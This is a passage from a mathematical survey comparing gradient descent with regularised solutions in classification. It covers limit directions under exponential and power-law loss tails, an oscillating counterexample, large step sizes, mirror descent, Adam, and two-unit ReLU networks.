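According to Wu and colleagues, the sharp analyses of gradient descent for least squares do not carry over to logistic regression because its Hessian changes. They also considered applying least-squares ideas locally, near the weights with the lowest expected loss on new data, but saw no reason to expect gradient descent to pass near those weights on its way to infinity, let alone stay there for long.

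We could solve gradient flow exactly in the earlier sections only because the two points are at right angles. Each score then follows its own equation, dz_i/dt = (‖x_i‖²/n)(−ℓ′(z_i)), which we can integrate. When examples are not at right angles, raising the score of one changes the score of another, so we can no longer solve the equations one at a time.

### What we can still compute in the limit

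For an exponential tail, ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. The dual of this quadratic program is to maximise

Σ α_i − ½‖Σ α_i x_i‖² over α_i ≥ 0

The support vectors all have a score of exactly 1 under ŵ, so if we knew which points they were, we could find the α_i by solving linear equations. But no formula gives the list of support vectors, so a solver has to search for it. In the earlier data set, with n − 1 copies of (0.1, 0.1) and one point (0.6, −0.8), both distinct points are support vectors, and setting their scores equal gives the direction (9, 5).

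For a power-law tail, ū is proportional to Σ s_i^(−(b+1)) x_i, as in the previous section. This is a fixed-point condition, because the scores s_i themselves depend on ū. On the same data set, the equations that Ji and colleagues used to bound the margin reduce to a single equation for the ratio r = u_1/u_2:

((6r − 8)/(r + 1))^(b+1) = (8r + 6)/((n − 1)(r − 1))

For the loss 1/z this is a cubic equation, and with n = 101 its solution is r ≈ 1.577. For 1/z³ it has degree five, and equations of degree five have no general formula using roots. So there may be no such formula for the limit even with only two distinct points in the plane. ū is still easy to compute, because minimising Σ s_i^(−b) over vectors of length at most 1 is a convex problem.

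On data sets where the vector Σ x_i gives every example the same score, one formula works for every convex, strictly decreasing loss. At any positive multiple of Σ x_i, the slopes −ℓ′(z_i) are all equal, so the negative gradient also points along Σ x_i. A vector w is a regularised solution if the negative gradient at w points along w, so w̄(B)/B is Σ x_i/‖Σ x_i‖ for every B. Least squares with all targets equal to 1 ends in the same direction.

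Examples of equal length at right angles to one another meet this condition. Random data in very high dimensions often come close, because the examples have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) covers the approximate version of this agreement, where *interpolation* means fitting every target exactly.

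### Which tails lead to a fixed limit problem

For any loss, w̄(B) is proportional to Σ −ℓ′(Bs_i)x_i, where the s_i are the scores under w̄(B)/B. Its direction depends on the slopes ℓ′(Bs_i) only through their ratios. If one example scores c times as much as another, the ratio of their slopes is ℓ′(cz)/ℓ′(z), where z is the lower-scoring example's score at length B. A limit problem that does not involve B exists only if these ratios converge as z grows.

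Suppose the ratio tends to a positive, finite number g(c) for every c > 0. Rescaling by c and then by d is the same as rescaling by cd, so g(cd) = g(c)g(d). Since −ℓ′ never increases, g must be a power of c:

−ℓ′(cz)/−ℓ′(z) → c^(−(b+1)) as z → ∞, for every c > 0

Mathematicians call a function with this property regularly varying. Here b cannot be negative, because otherwise the loss would not stay above 0.

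Ji and colleagues proved that the limit direction exists under a stronger condition, that −ℓ′(z) divided by az^(−(b+1)) tends to 1 as z grows, for some fixed a and b. Their comparison of gradients extends to every regularly varying slope as follows.

1. *The scores stay away from 0.* Let s be the lowest score under w̄(B)/B. The argument that gave ū a positive margin shows that if s is below γ̂/2, then −ℓ′(Bs) is at most 2n/γ̂ times −ℓ′(Bγ̂). If s were below cγ̂, then −ℓ′(Bs) would be at least −ℓ′(Bcγ̂), which for large B is about c^(−(b+1)) times −ℓ′(Bγ̂). For a small enough c this exceeds the limit of 2n/γ̂. So s stays above some fixed positive number once B is large.
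2. *The weights of the examples converge.* For scores between that number and 1, −ℓ′(Bs)/−ℓ′(B) tends to s^(−(b+1)). The convergence is uniform because −ℓ′ is monotone and the limit is continuous.
3. *Every possible limit satisfies the fixed-point condition.* The vectors w̄(B)/B all have length 1, so some sequence of growing B makes them converge to a unit vector u. Dividing Σ −ℓ′(Bs_i)x_i by −ℓ′(B) and passing to the limit shows that u is proportional to Σ s_i^(−(b+1)) x_i, now with the scores under u.
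4. *Only one vector satisfies it.* The condition in step 3 is the optimality condition for minimising Σ s_i^(−b) over vectors of length at most 1, and that problem has a single solution ū. Every convergent sequence therefore has the same limit, so w̄(B)/B tends to ū.

By the equivalence, gradient descent with a small enough step converges in direction to ū as well.

For example, this argument covers a loss equal to (1 + ln z)/z for large z, but the stronger condition does not. The slope of this loss is −(ln z)/z², which no multiple of a power of z matches. The loss has the same limit direction as 1/z, but w̄(B) approaches it slowly because ln(cz)/ln z approaches 1 slowly. For the two points, w̄(B) is 1.2° from the limit at B = 100 and 0.3° at B = 1,000,000.

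The argument also covers b = 0. For a loss that equals 1/ln z for large z, the ratio ℓ(cz)/ℓ(z) tends to 1 for every c, so comparing loss values does not determine the direction. The ratio of the slopes still tends to 1/c. The limit problem in step 4 becomes maximising Σ ln s_i, which is equivalent to maximising the product of the scores. For the two points, the solution is (0.71, 0.71).

E and Wojtowytsch obtained the power mean in the previous section by applying the inverse of the loss to the risk at length B and dividing the result by B. For the exponential loss, this quantity tends to the margin. They also proved that the limit is the margin whenever multiplying the loss by a constant shifts the score by an amount that becomes negligible relative to the score.

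With an exponential tail, the ratio −ℓ′(cz)/−ℓ′(z) tends to 0 when c is above 1 and to infinity when c is below 1, as if b were infinite. Any loss with this property passes the ratio test from the previous section, so its limit direction is û.

No other convex loss that decreases to 0 gives a limit direction on every separable data set. To see why, take two examples at right angles, the first √k times as long as the second. Let z be the score of the second example under w̄(B), and cz the score of the first. Because w̄(B) points along its negative gradient,

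−ℓ′(cz)/−ℓ′(z) = c/k

For a fixed z, the left side never increases with c and the right side always increases, so exactly one c solves the equation. If the direction converges for every k, then c also converges for every k. By varying k, we can recover the limit of the left side, g(c), at every c except where g jumps. Since g(cd) = g(c)g(d), g must be either a power of c or the extreme case produced by an exponential tail.

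### A loss that alternates forever

Soudry and colleagues asked whether the limit direction always exists, then assumed an exponential tail. Ji and colleagues answered the question with their 2-smooth loss that alternates between e^(−z) and 1/z. The data are again the copies of (0.1, 0.1) and the single point (0.6, −0.8). With n = 101, the pure exponential loss leads to the direction (0.874, 0.486) and the pure loss 1/z leads to (0.845, 0.535). These directions are 3.3° apart.

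The loss needs a long transition from e^(−z) to 1/z, because 1/z is larger and the loss has to keep decreasing. At a score of 10, e^(−z) is 0.000045, and 1/z does not fall below that until the score passes 22,026. In Ji and colleagues' construction, the loss follows its tangent for at most half a unit, flattens over the next unit, and then runs almost level until it meets 1/z. Starting from a score of 10, it can reach 1/z at about 88,000. The transition back to e^(−z) is shorter, because the tangent to 1/z at a score C reaches 0 at 2C, and the loss can join e^(−z) just after 2C + 1.

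The stretches must lengthen because the scores spread out as the weights grow. If two examples score 0.08 and 0.14 under a unit vector, their scores differ by 6 at B = 100 and by 60,000 at B = 1,000,000. A stretch of fixed length would soon be too short to contain both.

Suppose the loss follows 1/z over a stretch of scores starting at c, and let γ̄ be the margin of the limit direction for the pure loss 1/z. Ji and colleagues end the stretch at 2nc/γ̄ and consider the regularised solution with B equal to that end point.

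- The solution for the pure loss 1/z has a margin of at least γ̄/2 at this length, so all its scores are at least nc and its risk is at most 1/(nc).
- Any vector that gives some example a score below c has a risk above ℓ(c)/n, which is also 1/(nc). The regularised solution for the alternating loss therefore has no score below c.
- No example is longer than 1, so no score exceeds B. All the scores lie inside the stretch, where the alternating loss is equal to 1/z, and the two solutions coincide.

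The same argument applies to a stretch of e^(−z) that starts at a score a and ends at 2(a + ln n)/γ̂. Adding ln n to the score is enough, because it divides e^(−z) by n.

At the end of every stretch, w̄(B) is exactly the solution for one of the two pure losses, whose solutions have different limit directions. Ji and colleagues make the first stretch long enough that, from its end onward, each pure solution's direction is within a third of the distance between the two limits from its own limit. The direction of w̄(B) therefore keeps swinging across at least the middle third of the gap between the limits, so it has no limit. By the equivalence, gradient descent has no limit direction on these data either.

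The swings are extremely far apart. With n = 101, a first stretch of e^(−z) up to a score of 70 is long enough. The first stretch of 1/z then runs from a score near 10^31 to one near 10^34, and the next stretch of e^(−z) ends near 10^36. The second stretch of 1/z starts at a score with more than 10^35 digits.

Oscillation does not have to be this extreme to prevent convergence. Consider the loss

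ℓ(z) = (1 + ¼ sin(ln z) + ¼ cos(ln z))/z for z ≥ 1

and continue it below 1 along its tangent. It is convex and smooth, and it always lies between 0.64/z and 1.36/z. Its slope is −(1 + ½ sin(ln z))/z², so the ratio −ℓ′(cz)/−ℓ′(z) repeats the same cycle each time z grows by a factor of e^(2π), about 535. For the two points, the direction of w̄(B) swings back and forth between (0.81, 0.59) and (0.75, 0.66), which are 5° apart, once for every 535-fold increase in B. Gradient descent has no limit direction here either. Its length grows roughly like the cube root of the number of steps, so each cycle takes about 150 million times as many steps as had gone before.

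The same kind of failure occurs outside classification. In *Curiosities and counterexamples in smooth convex optimization*, Bolte and Pauwels (2020) built a smooth convex function of two variables with a single minimiser that no gradient-flow path approaches from a settled direction. They also built a regularised problem, minimising a linear function plus r times a fixed convex function over a square, whose solutions have no limit as r shrinks to 0. They attributed all their counterexamples to oscillations in curvature.

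## Dropping the assumptions: data, step sizes, losses and models

Real training rarely meets all the conditions of the equivalence theorem. Labels contradict one another, practitioners choose step sizes that sometimes raise the loss, and most run Adam on a neural network instead of gradient descent on a linear model. The theorem still holds under several of these changes, because its proof works under weaker assumptions than the theorem states. Other changes replace the Euclidean norm with another norm, and a few break the link between training and regularisation altogether.

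### Data that no line separates

We again replace x_i with y_i x_i so that every label is +1. Ji and colleagues split any data set into two parts. An example belongs to the separable part if some unit vector gives it a positive score and no other example a negative score. The remaining examples form the non-separable part. They are exactly the examples that have a positive coefficient in some non-negative combination of examples that adds up to zero, so their contributions to the gradient can cancel.

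Suppose the data contain the point (1, 0) twice, labelled once +1 and once −1, and the point (0.5, 0.8) labelled +1. The flipped examples are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0.5, 0.8). The first two sum to zero, so they form the non-separable part. The third is the separable part, because its score under the vector (0, 1) is 0.8, while the first two have a score of 0.

With the logistic loss and w = (a, b), the risk is

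R(w) = ⅓ [ln(1 + e^(−a)) + ln(1 + e^a) + ln(1 + e^(−0.5a − 0.8b))]

The first two terms are smallest at a = 0. The third falls to 0 as b grows, so the risk approaches ⅔ ln 2, about 0.462, without reaching it. Under gradient flow from zero, the first weight converges to 0 and the second grows logarithmically. The weights are about (0.005, 6.7) at time 1,000 and about (0.000005, 15.3) at time 1,000,000.

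For the general statement, let S be the set of all linear combinations of the non-separable examples, here the horizontal axis. Write w_S for the part of w in S and w_⊥ for the part perpendicular to S. Suppose the loss has a continuous, positive second derivative, and the step size meets the same conditions as before. Then the risk on the non-separable part has a unique minimiser v̄ in S, and Theorem 15 of Ji and colleagues has two parts:

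1. On both paths, w_S converges to v̄.
2. If the separable part is not empty, both paths grow without bound. If w_t/‖w_t‖ or w̄(B)/B converges, then so does the other, to the same direction, which is perpendicular to S.

The first part holds because the distance inequality implies that R(w_t) tends to its infimum. That infimum equals the minimum of the non-separable risk, because adding a long enough vector perpendicular to S can make the loss on the other examples arbitrarily small. The non-separable risk at w_t is at most R(w_t), so it also tends to its minimum, which only v̄ attains.

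The second derivative must be positive for v̄ to be unique. If the loss were linear for all scores below 1, the two contradictory examples would have the same total loss for every a between −1 and 1.

The separable proof compared w with a slightly longer vector along ū, and that comparison can fail here. Suppose the point (1, 0) carries the label +1 twice and −1 once. The minimiser v̄ is then (ln 2, 0), and the infimum of the risk over the four examples is 0.477. Every multiple of ū = (0, 1) has a first weight of 0, so its risk stays above 0.519. Ji and colleagues therefore left w_S alone and stretched only the perpendicular part:

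R(w_S + (1 + α)‖w_⊥‖ū) ≤ R(w)

once R(w) is close enough to its infimum. Both sides contain the same w_S, so the tangent inequality now restricts only the motion perpendicular to S, and the rest of the argument goes through with w_⊥ in place of w. It also needs a positive margin on the separable part. Ji and colleagues proved a lower bound of γ̂²/(8m), where m is the number of separable examples and γ̂ is the largest margin on them among unit vectors perpendicular to S.

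### Steps that raise the risk

The theorem requires every step to lower the risk. *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses* (Bao, Sakaue and Takezawa, 2025) includes an experiment on a small data set where large steps violate this condition. After flipping, the data set consists of two copies each of (1, 0.2) and (−2, 0.2), and its maximum-margin direction is (0, 1). Gradient descent on the logistic loss, started at zero with a step size of 16, goes as follows.

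| Step | w_t | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.69 |
| 1 | (−4.0, 1.6) | 1.85 |
| 3 | (−12.1, 4.8) | 5.57 |
| 6 | (−12.4, 9.5) | 5.26 |
| 9 | (−12.5, 14.1) | 4.82 |
| 12 | (−7.4, 17.9) | 1.94 |
| 13 | (0.4, 19.4) | 0.029 |
| 14 | (−0.2, 19.5) | 0.019 |

The first weight swings from side to side, because correcting one example misclassifies the other. Both examples push the second weight upwards, so it grows at every step until it is large enough to classify both correctly despite these swings. From step 13 on, the risk falls steadily. With a step size of 1.5, the risk never rises on these data, but it is still about 0.5 after 14 steps.

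Wu and others (2023) proved that, with the logistic loss and any constant step, the risk tends to 0 and the direction tends to û. Gong and Li (2026) note in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that this proof requires non-degenerate data. We can remove that restriction by applying the theorem of Ji and colleagues from a later step s, if no example is longer than 1 and the risk at s is at most 1/(2η).

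- The cap η ≤ 1/(2R(w_s)) then holds with w_s as the starting point.
- For the logistic loss, ℓ″ ≤ −ℓ′ ≤ ℓ, so the curvature of the risk at any w is at most R(w). The next step changes each score by at most ηR(w_s) ≤ ½, which can raise the curvature by a factor of at most e^(1/2). The curvature along the step is therefore below 0.83/η.
- A step of η lowers the risk by at least (η/2)‖∇R‖² whenever the curvature along it is at most 1/η. The risk is then lower still, so the same holds for every later step.

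Gong and Li restate a 2024 bound on the time until the risk falls to 1/η, which holds for gradient descent started at zero with any constant step size η. After that the risk decreases monotonically towards 0, so it also falls below 1/(2η). The limit direction is therefore û for every constant step size and every separable data set, degenerate or not.

The same reasoning covers many losses without an exponential tail. Bao and colleagues restate the 2024 result for convex losses that decrease to 0, have a bounded slope and are *self-bounding*, which means that the slope is at most a constant times the loss, and that over a distance of less than 1 the loss rises above its tangent by at most a constant times the current slope times the squared distance. With these losses too, gradient descent with any constant step eventually reaches a stage in which the risk falls at every step. The self-bounding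 property gives the required decrease per step, so the equivalence holds from that point on. One such loss is (√(z² + 4) − z)/2, which behaves like 1/z for large z. Gradient descent with this loss on the two points in the plane from the earlier sections tends to (0.78, 0.62), the same limit as for 1/z, however large the constant step.

On non-separable data, the first part of Theorem 15 can fail when the steps are large. In the three-example data set above, take the logistic loss and η = 24. Once b is large, the third example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and the first weight follows a → a − 8 tanh(a/2). This rule has a stable cycle between about 3.83 and −3.83, and gradient descent from zero ends up in it. The risk then stays near 1.29 instead of approaching 0.462. The direction still tends to (0, 1), because b keeps growing while a stays bounded.

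Two papers from October 2026 show how quickly the risk can fall with large steps. Gong and Li proved that on separable data the oscillating phase lasts at most C(ln η)^p steps once η is above a threshold, where p depends only on the margin and the number of dimensions the data span. The earlier bound was proportional to η. If the margin is at least 1/√2 and no example has norm above 1, there is no oscillating phase. Each flipped example is then within 45° of û, so no two are more than 90° apart, and an update for one never lowers the score of another.

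Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*, proved that gradient descent from zero on the multiclass logistic loss can reach any target loss in the same number of steps, at most 4n/γ² + 1, where γ is the margin, provided the step size η grows as the target shrinks. They divide the weights by η in the proof, and as η goes to infinity, the rescaled path becomes that of the perceptron, a 1958 algorithm that adds up the misclassified examples and stops when none is left.

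Neither paper improves on the known results about direction, and the perceptron connection suggests that huge steps make the direction worse for a very long time. On the data set in the table, the perceptron stops after 13 steps at (−0.25, 1.3), so gradient descent with η = 10,000 is at (−2,500, 13,000) after the same number of steps. The risk is about 2 × 10^(−44), but the classifier is 10.9° from û and its margin is 4% of the maximum. The gradient is so small that gradient descent needs more than 10^1,000 further steps to come within 1° of û.

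*Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, November 2026) studies this delay for moderately large steps. It splits the weights into a part along û and a part perpendicular to it. Its simplest illustration is the function e^(−x)y², on which each step multiplies y by 1 − 2ηe^(−x) and adds ηe^(−x)y² to x. While e^(−x) is above 1/η, y changes sign and grows at every step. But a large y increases x, which lowers e^(−x) until y starts to shrink.

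Whether the part across û then disappears depends on the support vectors. Suppose the flipped examples are (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1). By symmetry û is (1, 0, 0), and the first two examples are the support vectors. The first weight grows like ln t, so the curvature falls like 1/t in the second coordinate and like 1/t² in the third. Each step of gradient descent multiplies an error in either coordinate by 1 minus a constant times the curvature in that coordinate. The product of the factors 1 − c/t tends to 0, but the product of the factors 1 − c/t² doesn't, so an error in the third coordinate never vanishes.

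In an experiment of this kind, Tarmoun and colleagues used steps of one to three times the stability threshold at the start. At every time they plotted, larger steps left a larger leftover error and a larger angle to û. On other data, larger steps can have the opposite effect. The direction of the weights still tends to û in every case, because the weights grow without bound while the leftover error stays bounded. Tarmoun and colleagues verified the assumptions of their theory only for data with this mirror symmetry.

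### Losses that reach zero at a finite score

Bao and colleagues also studied losses for which a score of m or more costs nothing. They call the smallest such m the separation margin. Their losses have the form

ℓ(z) = max over μ from 0 to 1 of (−zμ − φ(μ))

where φ is a convex function with φ(0) = φ(1) = 0. These are *Fenchel–Young losses* for two classes. If φ(μ) = μ ln μ + (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ), the result is the logistic loss. If φ(μ) = μ² − μ, it is the modified Huber loss, which equals (1 − z)²/4 for scores from −1 to 1 and 0 above that. The loss is 0 when the maximum lies at μ = 0, which happens for z ≥ −φ′(0). The modified Huber loss therefore has m = 1. For the logistic loss, φ′ goes to minus infinity at 0, so the loss never reaches 0.

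As with the hinge loss, the risk on separable data then reaches 0 at finite weights, and the equivalence theorem does not apply.

Gradient descent still converges for any constant step size. Bao and colleagues proved this with the perceptron argument. As long as the risk is above ε, some example has a slope bounded away from 0, so each step adds at least a fixed amount to ⟨w_t, û⟩. If the loss has a separation margin, the length of w_t stays below a bound that does not grow with t, and ⟨w_t, û⟩ can't exceed that length. So the risk falls below ε after finitely many steps. The number of steps is of order ε^(−1/2) for a rescaled version of the modified Huber loss and ε^(−1/3) for another loss in the family, built from the Rényi entropy. The same argument gives about 1/ε for the logistic loss.

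These results don't determine the direction. Bao and colleagues left open whether losses with a separation margin also lead gradient descent towards the maximum margin, and the example with two points in the plane shows how much the answer depends on the details. In that example, the modified Huber loss gives a risk of 0 for any vector with a first weight of at least 2 and a second weight of at least 1.

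| Start | Step size | Final weights | Margin (maximum 0.447) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | small | (2, 1) | 0.447 |
| (4, 0) | small | (4, 1) | 0.243 |
| (0, 0) | 32 | (4, 8) | 0.224 |

In the first row gradient descent ends in the maximum-margin direction. In the others it stops as soon as the risk is 0. The weights then stop growing, so the start and the early steps can still affect their final direction. Sun and colleagues give a similar example for the hinge loss, in which changing the step size from 2 to 3 changes the final weights from (1, 2, 1) to (2, 1, 3). The penalised solutions still go to û, as Rosset and colleagues showed, so any general result would have to restrict the start and the step size, which the equivalence theorem hardly does.

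### Updates that measure distance differently

The proof of the distance inequality begins by expanding ‖w_{t+1} − w‖². The cross term contains ∇R(w_t) only because the update is w_{t+1} − w_t = −η∇R(w_t), so an algorithm with a different update needs a different notion of distance.

Mirror descent has one built in. It starts from a strictly convex function ψ, called the potential, and updates the gradient of ψ instead of the weights:

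∇ψ(w_{t+1}) = ∇ψ(w_t) − η∇R(w_t)

With ψ(w) = ½‖w‖² this is gradient descent. The distance that goes with ψ is the Bregman divergence, which is the height of ψ at w above its tangent at v:

D(w, v) = ψ(w) − ψ(v) − ⟨∇ψ(v), w − v⟩

For ½‖w‖² it is half the squared Euclidean distance. Sun and colleagues use an exact identity for D(w, w_t) − D(w, w_{t+1}). If the step is small enough for ψ − ηR to be convex, then dropping two non-negative terms from the identity gives

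D(w, w_{t+1}) ≤ D(w, w_t) + η(R(w) − R(w_{t+1}))

which is the old inequality with the new distance. They also define the regularisation path with the norm that ψ induces. To compare directions, they need ψ to be homogeneous, which means that multiplying w by c > 0 multiplies ψ(w) by a fixed power of c. An example is ψ(w) = (1/p) Σ |w_j|^p with p > 1. With these changes, mirror descent follows the regularisation path for every strictly decreasing loss, and with the exponential or logistic loss it maximises the margin per unit of the new norm.

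Steepest descent generalises gradient descent in another way, by fixing a norm and moving in the direction v that minimises ⟨∇R(w_t), v⟩ + ½‖v‖². With the Euclidean norm this is gradient descent, and with the sum of absolute values (the ℓ1 norm) it is coordinate descent. With the largest absolute entry (the max-norm), every weight moves by the same amount, in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient entry.

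There is no Bregman divergence for a general norm, so the proof needs a different measure of progress. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the limit direction of steepest descent for strictly decreasing losses such as the logistic loss. For the exponential loss, the proof that avoids expanding around ŵ still works when the chosen norm replaces the Euclidean one, and the margin in that norm tends to its maximum. That proof does not show that steepest descent follows the regularisation path when the loss has a polynomial tail.

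A single example shows how much the limits can differ. Suppose the only flipped example is (0.6, 0.8) and the weights start at zero. The weights are scaled so that the larger is 1.

| Method | Limit direction | Score of the new input (1, −0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent (ℓ1) | (0, 1) | −0.70 |
| Mirror descent, p = 1.5 | (0.56, 1) | −0.14 |
| Gradient descent | (0.75, 1) | 0.05 |
| Mirror descent, p = 3 | (0.87, 1) | 0.17 |
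| Sign descent (max-norm) | (1, 1) | 0.30 |

All five fit the training example perfectly, and they disagree about the new input.

Gunasekar and colleagues found that this pattern fails for the squared loss. Steepest descent in the ℓ_{4/3} norm converges to a minimiser that depends on the step size, and even with infinitesimal steps it isn't the one with the smallest norm. In classification, the growth of the weights removes that dependence for some methods, but not for AdaGrad. AdaGrad divides each weight's step by the square root of its accumulated squared gradients, and its limit direction depends on the starting point and the step size even with strictly decreasing losses.

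### Adam and small batches

Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the root of a running average of the squared gradient, separately for each weight. On the full data set, numerator and denominator shrink together and the update is close to sign descent. Adam without a stability constant therefore goes to the max-norm margin, whereas with the constant it goes to the Euclidean margin (see the section on linear classifiers). *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) reports a run with the constant in which the weights first moved towards the max-norm margin. They turned towards the Euclidean margin only after a very long time, when the gradients had become small compared with the constant.

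The results change again with small batches, which practitioners use to compute gradients. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, analysed Adam without a stability constant when it processes one example per step in a fixed cycle. The denominator then accumulates the squares of the individual gradients, which do not cancel as the gradients themselves do in the average. Baek and colleagues first considered data in which all the entries of an example have the same absolute value, such as (3, 3, −3, −3), which makes the denominator the same for every model weight. Over one pass through the data, the update is close to a rescaled gradient step in which example i has a weight a_i between two positive constants c_1 and c_2. The weights a_i change from pass to pass and need not converge.

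Since gradient descent on a changing objective has no single regularisation path to follow, Baek and colleagues adapted the argument of Ji and colleagues to all the weighted objectives at once. Let w̄ minimise the weighted risk among vectors of length at most B, and let z be its lowest score. For N examples and the exponential loss,

c_1 e^(−z) ≤ (weighted risk of w̄) ≤ (weighted risk of Bû) ≤ N c_2 e^(−Bγ̂)

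so the margin of w̄/B is at least γ̂ − ln(N c_2/c_1)/B. This bound is the same for every choice of weights in the allowed range. With 10 examples, c_2/c_1 = 100 and B = 1,000, it is within 0.007 of γ̂. Every weighted path therefore tends to û at a common rate.

As in the old proof, once w is longer than some length, (1 + α)‖w‖û then has a weighted risk no higher than that of w, and the same length works for all the weightings. The comparison of motion along û with growth in length follows as before. Adam's update differs from the weighted gradient step, which adds an error in each pass, but these errors have a finite sum when the step size is (t + 2)^(−a) with a above 2/3. So if the loss tends to 0, per-sample Adam converges on such data to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction û, whereas full-batch Adam converges to the max-norm maximum-margin direction.

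The proof needs a loss with an exponential tail. With the loss 1/z, reweighting or duplicating examples changes the limit direction, so if the weights kept changing, there would be no fixed direction to prove convergence to.

For general data, Baek and colleagues replaced Adam with a simplified version that approximates it when Adam averages squared gradients very slowly. If this version converges in direction, its limit maximises a margin in a norm that depends on the solution, so they computed the limit by fixed-point iteration. On 10 random points in 50 dimensions, per-sample Adam approached the computed direction, which was neither the Euclidean nor the max-norm solution. On another data set it approached the max-norm solution, so no single norm describes its bias.

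Nacson and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent still converges in direction to û, so small batches alone do not change the limit, but rescaling each batch separately does. With one example per step, the gradient is a positive multiple of −x_i, so normalising it to length 1 removes any dependence on the loss. Each pass then adds the same vector, Σ x_i/‖x_i‖, to the weights, whatever their current values. For the two points in the plane, the direction tends to (0.71, 0.71), with a margin of 0.35. For the data set with 100 copies of (0.1, 0.1) and one point (0.6, −0.8), it tends to about (0.71, 0.70), and the single point stays misclassified however long training runs.

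In *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, Li, Tang and Zou (2026) reached the same conclusion for normalised steepest descent in general norms. Without momentum (a running average of past gradients), their worst-case analysis guarantees correct classification only for full batches. With momentum, small batches reach a margin close to the maximum, and the gap closes as the batch or the momentum grows. Variance reduction, which corrects each batch gradient with a full gradient from the start of the pass, recovers the full-batch limit exactly for any batch size, but more slowly.

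### Several classes and neural networks

With k classes, a linear model has one weight vector per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin of a weight matrix of norm 1 is the smallest difference, over all examples and wrong classes, between the right class's score and the wrong class's score. In their survey, Musat and Boumal credit Soudry and colleagues, and later Ravi and others, with proving that gradient descent with small steps on the multiclass logistic loss tends to the matrix with the largest margin. Fan and colleagues proved the corresponding result for normalised steepest descent in a wide range of matrix norms, with a margin gap of order 1/√t, and for full-batch Adam, with a gap of order t^(−1/3). Neither rate worsens as the number of classes grows. These results are for losses with exponential tails, so they extend the maximum-margin result but not the equivalence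 for general losses.

Neural networks are harder, because their risk is not convex in the weights. The best-understood networks are homogeneous: multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. For such a network f with weights θ, the margin problem is

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

According to the survey in Fan and colleagues, steepest descent, which includes gradient descent, converges in homogeneous networks to a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions of a problem of this kind. For a linear classifier, only the solution satisfies these conditions, but for a network, points that are not optimal can satisfy them too.

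Regularised solutions approach the global maximum margin, at least with the exponential loss. If γ* is the largest possible value of the lowest output y_i f(θ; x_i) among weights of length 1, some θ of length B has a risk of at most e^(−γ*B^L). The regularised solution has no higher risk, so its lowest output is at least γ*B^L − ln n. Dividing by B^L shows that its margin tends to γ* as B grows.

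A network with two hidden units is enough to separate the two limits. Let

f(x) = v_1 max(0, ⟨u_1, x⟩) + v_2 max(0, ⟨u_2, x⟩)

and let the data be two unit vectors x_1 and x_2 at an angle of 100°, both labelled +1. Start gradient descent at u_1 = x_1, u_2 = x_2 and v_1 = v_2 = 1. The first unit outputs 0 on x_2, so only x_1 affects it, and each update lengthens u_1 without turning it. The second unit does the same for x_2. When θ has length B, both examples have an output of B²/4.

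The regularised solution instead uses the direction halfway between the examples, so that a single unit responds to both. The output is then (B²/2) cos 50°, or about 0.32B², which is 29% higher. Gradient descent does not find this solution, because a unit that starts at x_1 would have to turn by 10° before x_2 affected it. The same is true if the unit starts slightly away from x_1. Here gradient descent and the regularised solutions both converge in direction, but to different limits.

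## Same direction is not the same point

For a linear classifier on separable data, gradient descent and the regularised solutions approach the same direction, but training always stops at a finite time. To compare them at finite times, we pair each iterate w_t with a penalised solution u_λ and measure the distance between the two. The usual pairing is λ = 1/(ηt), so longer training corresponds to a weaker penalty.

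### One minimiser

Suggala and colleagues proved a bound for strongly convex functions f, whose curvature is at least some m > 0 in every direction, here also with an upper limit M. For gradient flow from zero,

‖w(t) − u_λ‖ ≤ (‖∇f(0)‖/m) · (e^(−mt) − c/(c − 1 + e^(cMt)))

where c = 2m/(m + M) and 1/λ = (e^(cMt) − 1)/(cm). The first term in the brackets limits how much of the initial gradient is left on the flow at time t, and the second does the same for the regularisation path. Adding each path's distance from the minimiser would give the same expression with a plus sign, which does not vanish at t = 0. If m = M, the bound is zero and the two paths coincide.

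In the least-squares fit to the two points in the plane, m is 0.125 and M is 0.5. At t = 8, the bound on the distance is 1.23, and the actual distance is 0.55. The simpler pairing λ = 1/t gives a distance of 0.32, so the pairing in the theorem is not the best one. Suggala and colleagues expected a better choice to tighten the bound.

Qian and Qian (2019), in *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses*, considered convex penalties in general, not just ℓ2. They studied when all the points on a path are solutions for the same convex penalty, with only its strength changing. For gradient flow, their main necessary condition is that the flow keeps moving away from every point it has already passed. Conversely, they proved that a discrete path that meets their geometric condition has such a penalty, and that a continuous path has one to any desired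 accuracy.

Neither result covers logistic regression on separable data. Qian and Qian assume that f has a minimiser, and the curvature of the logistic risk tends to 0 as the weights grow, so no m > 0 bounds it from below for the whole run.

### Many minimisers

The example in which Suggala and colleagues showed the two paths ending at different minimisers is

f(x, y) = (x + 1)²/(y + 100), for y > −100

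Every point with x = −1 is a minimiser. Suppose gradient flow starts at (2, 1) and the penalty measures distance from that point. The regularised solutions converge to the nearest minimiser, (−1, 1). Along gradient flow, (y + 100)² + (x + 1)²/2 stays constant, so the flow ends at (−1, 1.022). The difference is small because the start is far from the edge at y = −100. If the flow instead starts at (2, −99), it ends 1.35 from the nearest minimiser.

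The edge is essential to the example. Paik and colleagues proved that gradient descent ends at the minimiser nearest its start if the minimisers form a complete line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set. Let p be the nearest minimiser, at distance D from the start, and suppose gradient descent ended at a distance v from p. Take another minimiser q at distance L from p, on the opposite side from the end point. The start is √(D² + L²) from q and the end is L + v from it. Since the distance to a minimiser never increases,

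v ≤ √(D² + L²) − L

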